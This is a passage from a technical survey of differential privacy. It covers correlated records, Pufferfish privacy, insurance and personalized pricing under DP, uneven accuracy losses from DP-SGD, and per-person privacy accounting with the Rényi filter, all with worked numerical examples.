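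For example, suppose each record is 0 or 1 and an analyst wants the median. Changing one record can change the median only when the zeros and ones are almost evenly split, but ordinary DP has to allow for that case even when the actual data are far from it. Individual DP can give a much more accurate answer. However, the household of four would lose its kε limit, which was weak but ruled out a premium above $13,100.

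### A mother and son in one survey

Tschantz and colleagues use the example of a family to explain what DP does and doesn't promise when records are related. Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a DP survey about a genetic disease. Because their health is related, they wonder whether the guarantee is weaker for them.

Suppose for simplicity that Byron has the disease exactly when Ada does, that the other participants are unrelated to them, and that ε = 0.5. If both join, an observer who initially puts Ada's chance of having the disease at 2% could raise that estimate to at most 5.26%. If only Byron joins, the maximum is 3.26%. It is 2% only if both stay out, so Byron's decision also affects his mother's privacy.

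Whether DP's guarantee to Ada has held depends on the earlier distinction between causation and association. On the causal reading, DP limits how much her data point affects the output. If Ada writes the wrong answer on her form, her genes and Byron's form stay the same, and the probability of any output changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Statisticians write the probability after such a change as Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d)], where O is the output, D₁ is Ada's data point and "do" means that someone sets its value from outside. Tschantz and colleagues prove that ε-DP is equivalent to this limit holding for every data point in every possible population.

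On the associative reading, DP limits what the output reveals about Ada. It concerns Pr[O = o | D₁ = d], the probability of the output given what Ada's form says. Anyone who learns what Ada's form says also learns what Byron's says, so this probability can differ by a factor of e^(2ε) between two possible values of Ada's form. On this reading, an e^ε limit fails for Ada and for anyone else whose record is correlated with other people's.

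Much of the confusion comes from treating a person's data point and her actual condition as the same thing. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a scientist who could give Byron the disease. This would change his record but not that of his mother, Ada, because she didn't inherit her genes from him. If Ada's genes had been different from the start, both records would have changed, so her condition can affect the output by up to 2ε, while her data point can affect it by only ε. Adding her 2ε to Byron's ε gives 3ε, compared with 2ε under ordinary group privacy. Tschantz and colleagues consider the larger figure more reasonable for two separate people, since both lose some privacy, but they describe the choice as underexplored.

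The causal reading matters to a person deciding whether to join, while the associative reading matters to the participants as a group. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with research by Wang and Kosinski on predicting sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if researchers had trained such a model with differential privacy, anyone with a photograph of a person could use the model on her, whether or not she had taken part. Someone seriously worried about this would therefore have to persuade others to stay out too.

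### The dispute over independence

Researchers argued for years about whether DP assumes that people's records are independent. The argument began in 2011 with *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, in which Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected to the popular claim that DP protects privacy without any assumptions about the data.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that any useful release fails to protect someone's secret in some population. In a village of 1,000 people, for example, a disease might be so contagious that either everyone has it or nobody does. A noisy count at ε = 0.1 has an average error of 10, so it will be close to 0 or close to 1,000. Either result reveals every villager's status, even though changing a single record could not change the probability of any output by more than about 10.5%. A release is useful only if it can distinguish some datasets from others, and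 in some conceivable population that distinction reveals someone's secret. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that anyone who wants both privacy and useful results has to assume something about where the data came from.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proposed a stricter test, which requires a release to hide the evidence that a person took part in the process that produced the data. Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and they become friends there. Deleting Bob's account and connections leaves Alice and Charlie's friendship in the data, though it would not exist without him. According to Kifer and Machanavajjhala, a person's record can contain all the evidence of their participation only when the records are independent.

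This criticism led to several attempts to strengthen DP. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, describes an attack they presented in 2016 on location data from Gowalla, a social network. They used people's friendships to infer their sensitive locations from DP answers. Their proposed defence, dependent differential privacy, gives each pair of records a coefficient for how strongly one depends on the other, and adds more noise where the dependence is stronger.

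The defence requires the data holder to know these coefficients. Overestimating them is safe but adds unnecessary noise, while underestimating them weakens the guarantee. The method also works only with pairs of records, so it could miss a pattern that appears only across a whole family.

Liu and colleagues had written that DP "implicitly assumes" independent records. In the comments below the post, Frank McSherry objected that DP's guarantee holds whether or not records are independent. He suggested that Liu and colleagues instead describe their goal as a stronger guarantee, covering secrets about a person as well as secrets that come from her data.

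Mittal answered that withholding one's own record often isn't enough to keep a secret in genetic and social data. Removing a person's genome from a database may not protect him if a close relative's genome is still in it. McSherry accepted this but asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution. He added that, in a real sense, a person's genome is not only his own secret.

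McSherry also questioned how the Gowalla experiment measured leakage. Liu confirmed that the measured leakage stays above zero even at ε = 0 for an attacker who knows how the records are related. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so this leakage must come from what the attacker already knew. The experiment's totals therefore overstate how much the DP answers revealed.

McSherry was right about the definition, and Tschantz and colleagues point out that the two sides never disagreed about the mathematics. The causal and associative limits are the same under the assumptions described earlier, such as a "strong adversary" who knows every record but one. But that assumption can understate the risk, because a stranger learns everything from the count while someone who knows the status of 999 villagers learns nothing from it. Mittal's concern is closer to that of an insurance customer,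 whose premium depends on what the insurer believes.

### Between strangers and clones

Most relatives have data that is correlated but not identical. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, calculate how much protection an ε-DP release provides in such cases. They measure this protection with the inferential privacy parameter ν, defined so that seeing the output multiplies the odds of any claim about a person's data by at most e^ν.

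If records are independent, ν equals ε. For Athena and an identical twin whose record always matches hers, ν can be as high as 2ε, and for a group of n clones it can be as high as nε. Ghosh and Kleinberg then consider Zeus, whose data include all his descendants, with each child matching its parent only some of the time. They ask whether a few close relatives are more dangerous to him than many distant ones.

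A simple case suggests that weak links can add up to a lot. Suppose a noisy count at ε = 0.5 covers Zeus and ten of his children, each of whom shares his trait with 75% probability. An observer who knows everyone else's data starts with even odds on Zeus. If the published count is high enough, his own record multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or 1.65. Each child multiplies them by

(0.75e^0.5 + 0.25) / (0.25e^0.5 + 0.75) ≈ 1.28

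The ten children's records together contribute a factor of about 12, much more than Zeus's own record does. The observer's belief could rise from 50% to 95%. If Zeus stayed out, his children's records could still raise it to 92%.

Ghosh and Kleinberg also prove a general limit for weak correlations. They rate how strongly each person's data bear on every other person's, then add up the ratings for each person. If every total is at most 1 − m, for some positive m, then ν is at most 2ε/m. The limit is 4ε when the largest total is 0.5, and 20ε when it is 0.9. At ε = 0.1, a belief of 2% could rise to 2.95% under the first limit and to 13.1% under the second. At a total of 0.99 the limit is 200ε, which is useless, and above 1 there may be no limit that holds for every size of dataset.

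To keep ν below a chosen value, a regulator could use the formula to require that ε be at most mν/2. It would first need a credible estimate of m, which is probably much harder to get for a real population than for an example.

Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that when people's data tend to agree, as they do with heredity and contagion, no ε-DP method reveals more than a sum with Laplace noise, which is among the most common methods in use. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017) add that in some large networks of related people, ν grows gradually with ε up to a critical value and then jumps. Their equations match those for magnets, where a slight change in conditions can make all the atoms line up. A small increase in ε could therefore reduce people's privacy far more than the change in ε suggests.

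### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala followed their criticism with a framework called Pufferfish, which puts the limit directly on what an observer learns. The data holder makes two lists. One contains pairs of statements that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer". The other contains the beliefs that an observer might plausibly start with, including beliefs about how people's records are related. For every pair of statements s and s′, every starting belief θ on the list and every output y, a release must satisfy

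Pr[M(Data) = y | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = y | s′, θ]

Ordinary DP treats the dataset as fixed and only the noise as random. Here the dataset is random too, because the observer doesn't know it. By Bayes' rule, the output can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε, even when records are correlated. If the list includes an observer who knows that the household of four is fully dependent, the ceiling at ε = 0.5 falls back from 13.1% to 3.26%. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* presents this as a way to protect correlated data with less noise than treating each group as one record, since most groups are not fully correlated.

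In principle, Pufferfish could even limit the $1,000 increase Gertrude faced because of the coffee finding. Suppose the study records whether she dies within the year, and the data holder lists that as a secret, along with an observer like her insurer, who knows she drinks coffee and puts her chance of dying at 1%. At ε = 0.5, the release could raise that estimate to at most 1.64%, so her premium could not exceed about $1,640. But the published results would then have to be too vague about coffee to raise the estimate to 2%, and doctors with similar beliefs couldn't learn about the danger either. If the data holder leaves that observer off the list, the study can report its finding and her premium rises to $2,000.

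The guarantee depends on choices that the data holder may get wrong, since it does not cover an observer whose beliefs are missing from the list. Pufferfish has also been hard to put into practice. *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016) named a lack of suitable methods as the main obstacle. General methods now exist, but *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) finds that one of them adds more noise than necessary.

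A more serious problem is that Pufferfish guarantees may not hold when a method is used more than once. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) construct a method that reveals nothing about whether Bob has cancer when used once, but can reveal the whole dataset when used again. It publishes two complete datasets, the real one and a fake one drawn from the observer's starting beliefs, with the opposite answer about Bob. The dataset in which Bob has cancer always comes first. An observer who sees one pair can't tell which dataset is real, so the odds that Bob has cancer don't change and the method satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0. A second run publishes the same real dataset with a new fake one, so an observer can usually identify the real one because it appears in both pairs.

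Nobody would publish data this way, but the example means that an organisation cannot add up the εs of its Pufferfish releases as it can with DP. Bai and colleagues prove that the εs add up only if the method also satisfies conditions much like those of DP. They propose using existing DP methods with a smaller ε, chosen according to how strongly the records influence one another. If one infected person could have infected everyone else in a dataset, full protection would mean making the output look as if the dataset were empty, which they say would ruin the output's usefulness.

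### What an attacker learns about everyone else

In *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy*, Linda Lu and Karthik Sridharan consider an attacker who has stolen part of a dataset and wants to learn about the people in the rest of it. They measure how much seeing a release improves the attacker's prediction of a sensitive fact about one of those people, chosen at random. They average this improvement over the stolen samples and the noise, and take its value for the worst possible dataset. The result is the release's predictability, and a higher value means less privacy.

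Suppose a dataset has a million people and an attacker holds the records of 500,000 of them, all smokers. The attacker knows these people were selected because they smoke, so their records don't help predict whether the others do, and the attacker's best guess is that each of the others has a 50% chance of smoking. The data holder then publishes the overall share of smokers with Laplace noise at ε = 0.001, an extremely strict privacy setting.

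The published share is off by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, because one person can change a share of a million people by just one in a million. If the published share is 90%, the attacker doubles it and subtracts the 100% for the known half, which leaves 80% for the other half. Doubling the share also doubles the average error, to 0.2 points. An insurer with this estimate that charged non-smokers $1,000 and smokers $2,000 would raise its price for each unknown person from $1,500 to about $1,800.

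Lu and Sridharan prove this for a dataset of any size N, with ε = 1/√N. The attacker's expected squared error after the release is about 8/N. Before the release, the squared error in estimating the other half's share of smokers can be as large as 0.25, if everyone in that half smokes or nobody does. As N grows, ε shrinks towards zero while the attacker's gain in that case approaches 0.25. This is consistent with DP. In the example, each unknown person's own record can change the odds of any claim about her by only about 0.1%, but the group privacy limit for all 500,000 people is an ε of 500, which gives them almost no protection as a group.

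Conversely, predictability can allow a release that group privacy for the unknown half would forbid. If the stolen half is a random sample, the attacker can already estimate the share of smokers in the other half quite accurately. Publishing the exact overall share then adds very little to what the attacker knows, so predictability is low, even though an exact share doesn't satisfy DP at any finite ε.

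Lu and Sridharan propose using predictability alongside DP. Predictability covers conclusions about a population, which DP deliberately leaves out, but most of their results assume that the data holder knows how the attacker obtained the sample and which facts are sensitive. Because predictability is averaged over the unknown people, it can be low even when a few of them are badly exposed. It can also be low because the observer already knew a lot, as a large insurer with its own records would.

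## Quoting a price to a known customer

When a customer asks for a quote, the insurer feeds her details into a model it has already trained. DP training limits how much each training record can influence that model, but not how strongly the quote depends on her own details.

In the smoking study, an insurer used death counts with noise at ε = 1 to quote smokers about $2,000 and non-smokers about $1,000, with an average error of $1. Changing whether one participant died changes the probability density of any quote by at most a factor of e (about 2.7). But the density at a quote of $2,000 is e^1000 times as high for a smoker as for a non-smoker. The calculation therefore provides ε = 1 for a participant's death but ε = 1,000 for the customer's smoking, which is no protection.

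More data makes this worse. With 10 million people in each group, the noise in the premium shrinks to about a cent and the second figure rises to 100,000.

### Adding noise to the customer's own details

Suppose a regulator required the quote itself to satisfy DP with respect to whether the customer smokes. The simplest method is randomized response, the coin-flip technique from survey research. The customer's phone reports her true status with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite status otherwise, and the insurer sees only the report. At ε = 1, the report is true 73.1% of the time. If the insurer keeps its two prices, the expected quotes are

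smoker: 0.731 × $2,000 + 0.269 × $1,000 ≈ $1,731

non-smoker: 0.269 × $2,000 + 0.731 × $1,000 ≈ $1,269

| ε | Chance that the report is true | Smoker's expected quote | Non-smoker's expected quote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | $1,525 | $1,475 | $50 |
| 1 | 73.1% | $1,731 | $1,269 | $462 |
| 2 | 88.1% | $1,881 | $1,119 | $762 |
| 4 | 98.2% | $1,982 | $1,018 | $964 |

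Nobody actually pays $1,731. At ε = 1, 27% of smokers pay only $1,000 and 27% of non-smokers pay $2,000.

The insurer would probably change its prices too. If 20% of customers smoke, the old prices bring in $1,361 per customer at ε = 1, while the expected payout is $1,200. About 40% of the customers reported as smokers really smoke, so the break-even price is $1,405 for them and $1,084 for everyone else. At these prices, smokers pay $1,318 on average and non-smokers $1,170, a difference of only $148.

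Full protection (ε = 0) would mean charging everyone the same price, which would have to be $1,200 to break even. Smokers would pay $800 less than they cost and non-smokers $200 more. If a competitor could still ask about smoking and offer non-smokers $1,000, many non-smokers would leave, and the single price would have to rise.

However, a DP quote does not guarantee a smaller difference between what smokers and non-smokers pay on average. The insurer could instead charge $2,582 to customers reported as smokers and $418 to everyone else. At ε = 1, smokers would then pay $2,000 on average and non-smokers $1,000, the same as without DP. The privacy guarantee still holds, because choosing a price from the noisy report is post-processing. The limit on expected cost derived earlier allows a smoker's average quote to be up to e^ε times a non-smoker's, so the insurer can keep charging smokers double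 on average whenever ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Customers might well reject such random prices. But someone who renewed every year with fresh noise would pay close to her group's average over time, and each renewal's ε would add to her total privacy loss.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the insurer reads a customer's true answer about smoking on an application form and randomizes only the quote, the noise protects her answer from other people who see the quote, but not from the insurer.

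### Joint differential privacy

A service that tailors its output to each person can't hide that person's details in the output without making it less useful. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem for services that collect people's preferences and recommend an action to each of them, such as a route to drive. A good recommendation reveals a lot about the person who receives it, but normally nobody else sees it. The paper therefore proposes joint differential privacy, which allows a person's own recommendation to reveal her data but limits what other people's recommendations reveal about it.

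Suppose a mechanism M takes in all customers' details and returns a list of quotes, one for each customer. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ only in customer i's details, and let M₋ᵢ(D) be the list with her own quote left out. Joint DP requires that, for every customer i and every set S of possible lists,

Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This guarantee gives her strong protection from other people. Kearns and colleagues point out that it holds even if all the other customers collude against her, provided she keeps her own quote private. If she shows someone her $2,000 quote, that person can conclude that she smokes.

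If an insurer trains its model with DP on its own customers' records, then applies the model to each customer's details, its quotes satisfy joint DP. A customer's record can affect other people's quotes only through the model's parameters, and DP limits that effect. Her own quote can depend on her details in any way.

Kearns and colleagues wanted the guarantee partly to give people a reason to take part. Their service recommends an action that is close to the best one for each person, and withholding her information would barely change what everyone else does, so she has little to gain by opting out. An insurer, by contrast, does not design its quote to be the best one for the customer, and a smoker who could hide her habit would save $1,000.

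### Pricing algorithms that protect customers from one another

*Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2020) applies a form of joint DP to online shops. The shop doesn't know in advance how demand depends on the price and on customers' details, so it learns from each sale and adjusts its later prices. An outsider who asks for a price just before and just after a particular person's visit, and sees a slight rise, may be able to infer that she bought a certain medicine.

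A guarantee called anticipating DP limits how much one customer's details and purchase can change the probabilities of the prices offered to later customers. Earlier prices cannot depend on her data. The guarantee therefore limits what other customers, or outsiders posing as customers, can infer about her from the prices they are offered. It does not cover her own price, which the shop still sets using her age, location or credit score.

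Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang prove that if the guarantee covers a customer's own price, with ε below ln 2 and δ below 1/4, the worst-case loss of revenue grows in proportion to the number of customers. The randomized smoking report helps explain why. Even an insurer that knew the death rates perfectly would receive false reports about a fixed share of its customers, so its average loss per customer would never shrink. If the guarantee exempts a customer's own price, the average loss falls towards zero as the shop learns.

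The shop's algorithm adds noise when it estimates demand. Each new estimate uses up some of the privacy budget, so the algorithm makes one only when the information it has collected has roughly doubled. In the simplest simulation, with one personal trait, it makes at most 40 estimates for a million customers.

The simulations measured the revenue lost compared with a seller who already knew the demand pattern and charged each customer the most profitable price. If the highest possible price is $1,000, the main algorithm at ε = 1 lost an average of $4.19 per customer with 100,000 customers and $0.56 with a million. A version without privacy protection lost about $0.06 with a million customers. Adding noise to each customer's details before setting her price led to much larger losses of $9.82 with 100,000 customers and $9.53 with a million. The comparison slightly favors the main algorithm,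 because its two noisy steps each seem to use the stated ε, for a total of 2.

Stronger privacy did not get customers better deals in these simulations. Their average surplus, the value of a purchase to them minus its price, was higher at ε = 1 than at smaller values, which give stronger privacy. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang explain that a seller is less able to discriminate when ε is larger. This seems backwards, since they write elsewhere that stricter privacy limits a seller's ability to tailor prices. More likely, a noisier model sets worse prices, so some customers don't buy a product they would have bought at a better price.

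*Privacy-Preserving Personalized Revenue Management* (Lei, Miao and Momot, 2024) considers a firm that estimates demand from past sales records and sets a price for each new customer based on her details. DP limits what the pricing policy reveals about those records. With enough records, the firm can achieve a certain level of privacy while losing less revenue to the noise DP adds than to the ordinary error in estimating demand. Experiments with simulated data and records of online car loans confirmed this. The result benefits past customers, but it also means that a large firm can satisfy DP and personalize its prices almost as profitably as before.

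Both results require the firm to hold the true records. An earlier working paper version of Lei, Miao and Momot's study also covers local DP, which protects customers better but costs the firm much more revenue. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (2024) notes that local DP mainly protects customers' personal details.

*Differential Privacy in Personalized Pricing with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Miao and Wang, 2021) compares the two approaches when the firm makes few assumptions about the shape of demand. If the firm uses three personal details, the bound on its total loss from T customers grows roughly as T^0.71 when customers trust it with their records, and as T^0.8 under local DP. Ignoring constants, the second bound is about three times the first for a million customers at ε = 1. Chen, Miao and Wang also prove that no locally private method can do much better. Even under local DP,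 the firm in their model sees each arriving customer's details before it sets her price. The randomization applies to the information it can later use to set other people's prices.

### Sellers with less information

Hiding information from a seller can raise prices as well as lower them, as Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) show in *The Limits of Price Discrimination Under Privacy Constraints*. In their model, a seller divides customers into segments, such as postcodes, and sets one price for each. With probability β, a privacy mechanism replaces the true description of a segment with a random one. The seller knows β but not which descriptions are false.

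For example, suppose that in a segment of 100 customers, five would pay up to $1,000 for a product and the other 95 would pay up to $100. A seller who knows this charges $100 and earns $10,000, because charging $1,000 would bring in only $5,000. The five keen customers each save $900. Now suppose β is 20%, and the seller sees the true description but can't be sure of it. In the model, a random description could show any share of keen customers with equal probability, so the average share is 50%. The seller therefore expects 14% of the segment to be keen (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%) and charges $1,000, expecting to earn $14,000. The five keen customers lose their savings, the other 95 buy nothing, and the seller earns only $5,000.

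When the two groups' valuations are closer together, masking can instead lead the seller to choose a safer, lower price. Fallah and colleagues prove that masking always reduces both the highest and the lowest profit the seller can make across all possible segmentations. It raises the lowest surplus customers can get, but sometimes reduces the highest. Increasing β doesn't always strengthen these effects.

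A signal can hide every individual's details and still let a seller charge each of them the most they would pay. In *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare*, Kuwahara and Mikami (2026) consider a platform that knows what each customer would pay and makes a public announcement. The announcement must be statistically independent of each customer's valuation, so on its own it reveals nothing about her.

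In a simplified version of the method, two customers are each equally likely to value a product at $1,000 or $2,000. The platform announces only whether the two valuations match. After the announcement, each customer is still equally likely to have either valuation. But the seller can ask one customer for her valuation, use the announcement to work out the other's, and charge the other customer that amount. The seller then does the same in reverse. Neither customer can lower her own price by lying, because it depends only on the other's answer. If both tell the truth, the seller captures the entire surplus.

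Kuwahara and Mikami prove that the privacy rule still allows every division of the surplus between seller and customers that is possible without it. Their proof assumes that customers' valuations are independent and that customers answer truthfully, although customers in this example gain nothing from telling the truth.

This announcement would violate DP at any finite ε, because it changes with certainty if one customer's valuation changes and the other's stays the same. The result shows that a weaker rule, which only prevents a release from revealing anything about each person separately, may do nothing to limit prices, but it is not evidence against DP.

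Such models describe sellers who charge what customers are willing to pay. The insurer in the smoking example instead charges according to expected cost, so hiding information from it mainly shifts costs between customers.

### Noisy labels and discrimination in insurance

Noise can also help an insurer set prices that don't depend on a sensitive trait. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, by Zhang, Liu and Shi, compares three pricing rules. The first uses the trait directly. The second leaves it out, but other details can then act as proxies for it. The third, which Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates the customer's cost separately for each value of the trait, then averages these estimates using the same weights for everyone.

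Zhang, Liu and Shi simulate an insurance market in which 45% of customers are women but 80% of smokers are. Smoking adds 100 to a customer's expected claims, and being a woman over 40 adds 120. If the units are dollars, their formula gives these premiums for 50-year-olds:

| Pricing rule | Man who smokes | Woman who smokes | Man who doesn't | Woman who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | $400 | $520 | $300 | $420 |
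| Leaves sex out | $496 | $496 | $336 | $336 |
| Averages over sex with fixed weights | $454 | $454 | $354 | $354 |

When the insurer leaves sex out, smokers pay $160 more than non-smokers, although smoking adds only $100 to their costs. The other $60 arises because smoking indicates that a customer is probably a woman. Averaging with fixed weights removes the $60.

Calculating this average requires knowing how costs differ between men and women, but laws or privacy concerns may prevent the insurer from holding that information. In Zhang, Liu and Shi's method, the insurer sends its customers' other details and claims to a trusted third party. The third party holds a label for each customer's sex, which randomized response has made unreliable. It estimates the costs for each sex and returns the premiums.

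The third party has to correct for the false labels. Suppose 45% of the customers in some group are women, women cost $120 more than men on average, and 80% of the labels are right. About 77% of the customers labelled as women are women, as are 17% of those labelled as men. The average costs of the two labelled groups therefore differ by only $72. Since the third party knows how often labels are wrong, it can calculate the true difference of $120.

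This correction also magnifies random errors, especially when the labels are less reliable. In the simulations, accuracy fell only slightly when the share of true labels dropped from 90% to 80% (ε of about 2.2 and 1.4), but much more when it dropped to 70% (ε of about 0.85). Tests on 1,338 US health insurance records also showed larger errors with less reliable labels. If the third party has to estimate the labels' reliability, underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it.

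The noise protects customers' answers about their sex, but the choice of pricing rule removes the discrimination. The third party also returns separate cost estimates for men and women, and an insurer that knew a customer's sex could use them to charge women more. Under all three rules, smokers pay at least $100 more than non-smokers of the same sex.

### Errors that fall unevenly

The noise that protects training records can also make quotes less accurate, especially for small groups. In the smoking study, it changed premiums by only $1. The same noise would matter far more for a group of 100 people with a rare condition, where one extra death raises the estimated death rate by one percentage point and the premium by $1,000. The number of deaths in such a small group also varies by chance about as much as the noise does, so the quote would be unreliable even without DP.

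DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks with DP, can have a similar effect. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Without DP, the network recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, which were still common. With DP at ε = 6.23, it recognized 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

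Both steps of DP-SGD, clipping gradients and adding noise, contribute to the loss of accuracy on 8s. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended heavily on each of them. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the rare digit had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common ones. Clipping gradients to a length of 1 keeps a third of a gradient of length 3 but only a twelfth of one of length 12. The noise then more easily obscures what remains of the rare digit's contribution. Clipping without noise reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two steps.

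Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in data about people. They trained a model to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP reduced its accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. DP also reduced the accuracy of a model that judged whether tweets were positive or negative, and the loss was larger for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 training examples.

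Differential privacy (DP) can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but it does not always do so. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 points for an underrepresented one. But on two datasets about people, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. The effect depends on the type of model, the DP method and how complicated each group's data are. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise found that a model for classifying wildlife photos remained accurate for reptiles, although it had relatively few pictures of them.

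An insurance model that learns too little about a rare group will probably treat its members more like typical customers. That would raise premiums for a rare group with unusually low risk and lower them for one with unusually high risk.

In *Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019), Pujol, McKenna and colleagues studied unequal errors in public decisions based on differentially private statistics. They simulated assigning voting rights benefits, allocating federal funds and dividing parliamentary seats. They note that the noise may have negligible effects when it is small compared with the statistics behind a decision.

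A small error can matter when a decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose a district provides translated ballots if more than 10,000 residents need them, and the published count has Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, with an average error of 10. A district with 10,005 of these residents would wrongly miss out on translated ballots about 30% of the time, while the chance for a district with 10,100 is about one in 44,000.

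Corrections to noisy counts can also favour some places over others. If an agency sets negative counts to zero, a district with no eligible children will have an average count of five at ε = 0.1. When a fixed budget is divided according to these counts, many such districts together leave less money for the rest. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) proves that several rules broadly of this kind are inherently unfair when they use DP census data, including rules for allocating education funds and distributing COVID-19 vaccines. It also proposes ways to reduce the unfairness.

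More recent work on pricing has found that other privacy measures can cause uneven errors too. *Data Privacy in Pricing* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023, revised December 2025) finds that a firm's estimates of demand become biased when it deletes old data or when some customers hide their details. In the second case, prices move in opposite directions for those customers and for everyone else, which may hurt people on low incomes who try to protect their privacy. A firm can try to measure and correct the bias, but Chen, Hu and colleagues find that this can make very large pricing errors more likely.

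## What per-person privacy accounting counts and leaves out

DP training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others, and privacy loss also varies from person to person. A DP release has a single ε, which must hold even for the person whose record could influence the output most. Most records have much less influence. Individual privacy accounting computes a separate loss for each person, so an analysis can stop using a person's data before her loss gets too large.

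### Why one ε overstates most people's loss

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, give the example of a noisy average income for a neighbourhood. Removing someone whose income is close to the average hardly changes the result, but ordinary accounting assigns that person the same privacy loss as the richest resident. The same problem arises when training a model with DP-SGD. Ordinary accounting assumes every example's gradient reaches the clipping limit at every step, but an example the model already handles well usually has a much shorter gradient.

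Feldman and Zrnic measure each person's loss with the Rényi divergence. Like ε, it compares the probabilities of outputs with and without her record, but it takes a kind of average over the outputs instead of the largest ratio. A number α, called the order, sets how much weight large ratios get. If a person contributes q to a sum and the sum gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, her loss is

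α × q² / (2σ²)

The loss is proportional to q², so someone who contributes a third of the maximum has a ninth of the maximum loss. Losses from successive analyses add up. α multiplies every entry, so a ledger can omit it and record only q²/(2σ²). A total of κ in this ledger corresponds to an ordinary DP guarantee of ε = κ + 2√(κ × ln(1/δ)).

### The filter at work

Suppose a health insurer publishes the total number of claims its customers make each month. It counts at most three claims per customer and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 10, so counting c claims from a customer adds c²/200 to her privacy loss. The insurer gives each customer a total privacy loss budget of 0.09, which corresponds to ε of about 2.3 at δ = one in a million.

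Each month, the filter works out what it would cost to count each customer and adds this to her total so far. If the new total is within her budget, the filter counts her and records the cost. If not, it leaves her out of that month's count and charges her nothing. Here is the ledger for two customers:

| Month | Ruth's claims | Ruth's total loss | Carla's claims | Cost of counting Carla | Carla's total loss |
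|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| February | 1 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| March | 0 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
| April | 0 | 0.005 | 3 | 0.045 (left out) | 0.085 |
| May | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.090 |
| June | 0 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.005 (left out) | 0.090 |

In April, Carla has only 0.005 of her budget left, so the filter leaves her out. Her single claim in May uses up the rest. After that, none of her claims count.

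Ordinary accounting would count every customer as making three claims a month, so the insurer would have to stop publishing after February. If it continued until June, everyone's total privacy loss would be 0.27, or an ε of about 4.1. With the filter, it can publish indefinitely and the guarantee stays at an ε of 2.3 for everyone, but the published totals become less accurate. April's figure is missing Carla's three claims, and later figures will undercount by more as other frequent claimants use up their privacy budgets.

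Feldman and Zrnic needed a new proof that per-person accounting is safe, because standard composition theorems require privacy losses that are fixed in advance. An analyst may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, so nobody knows how much privacy a given person will lose from the next question. Feldman and Zrnic prove that each person's Rényi losses can be added up as they arise, as long as nobody's total can exceed the budget.

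The filter must also avoid revealing information about people when it excludes them. Whether it counts Carla depends only on her own claims and the totals already published. If the rule for each customer also depended on other customers' records, Carla's record could affect who else is counted, and she could keep losing privacy after the filter had dropped her.

The same method works for training models. Feldman and Zrnic trained a network to recognize handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, using the filter to keep training on examples that had privacy budget left. This raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6% when they had tuned the training carefully, but from 84.5% to 92.3% when they had set the clipping limit too high. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the filter to boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees.

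### Which records lose the most

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimated a separate ε for every training image in four classification tasks. They tracked the length of each image's gradient during training, without dropping any images, so their figures apply to one particular trained model and leave the worst-case guarantee unchanged.

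Privacy losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and from 0.1 to 4.5 when the task was to classify faces by gender. How far the typical loss fell below the worst case depended on the task. Only about 3% of handwritten digits reached the worst case, and the median loss was 0.43. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, about 35% of images reached it and the median was 6.7, not far below the maximum.

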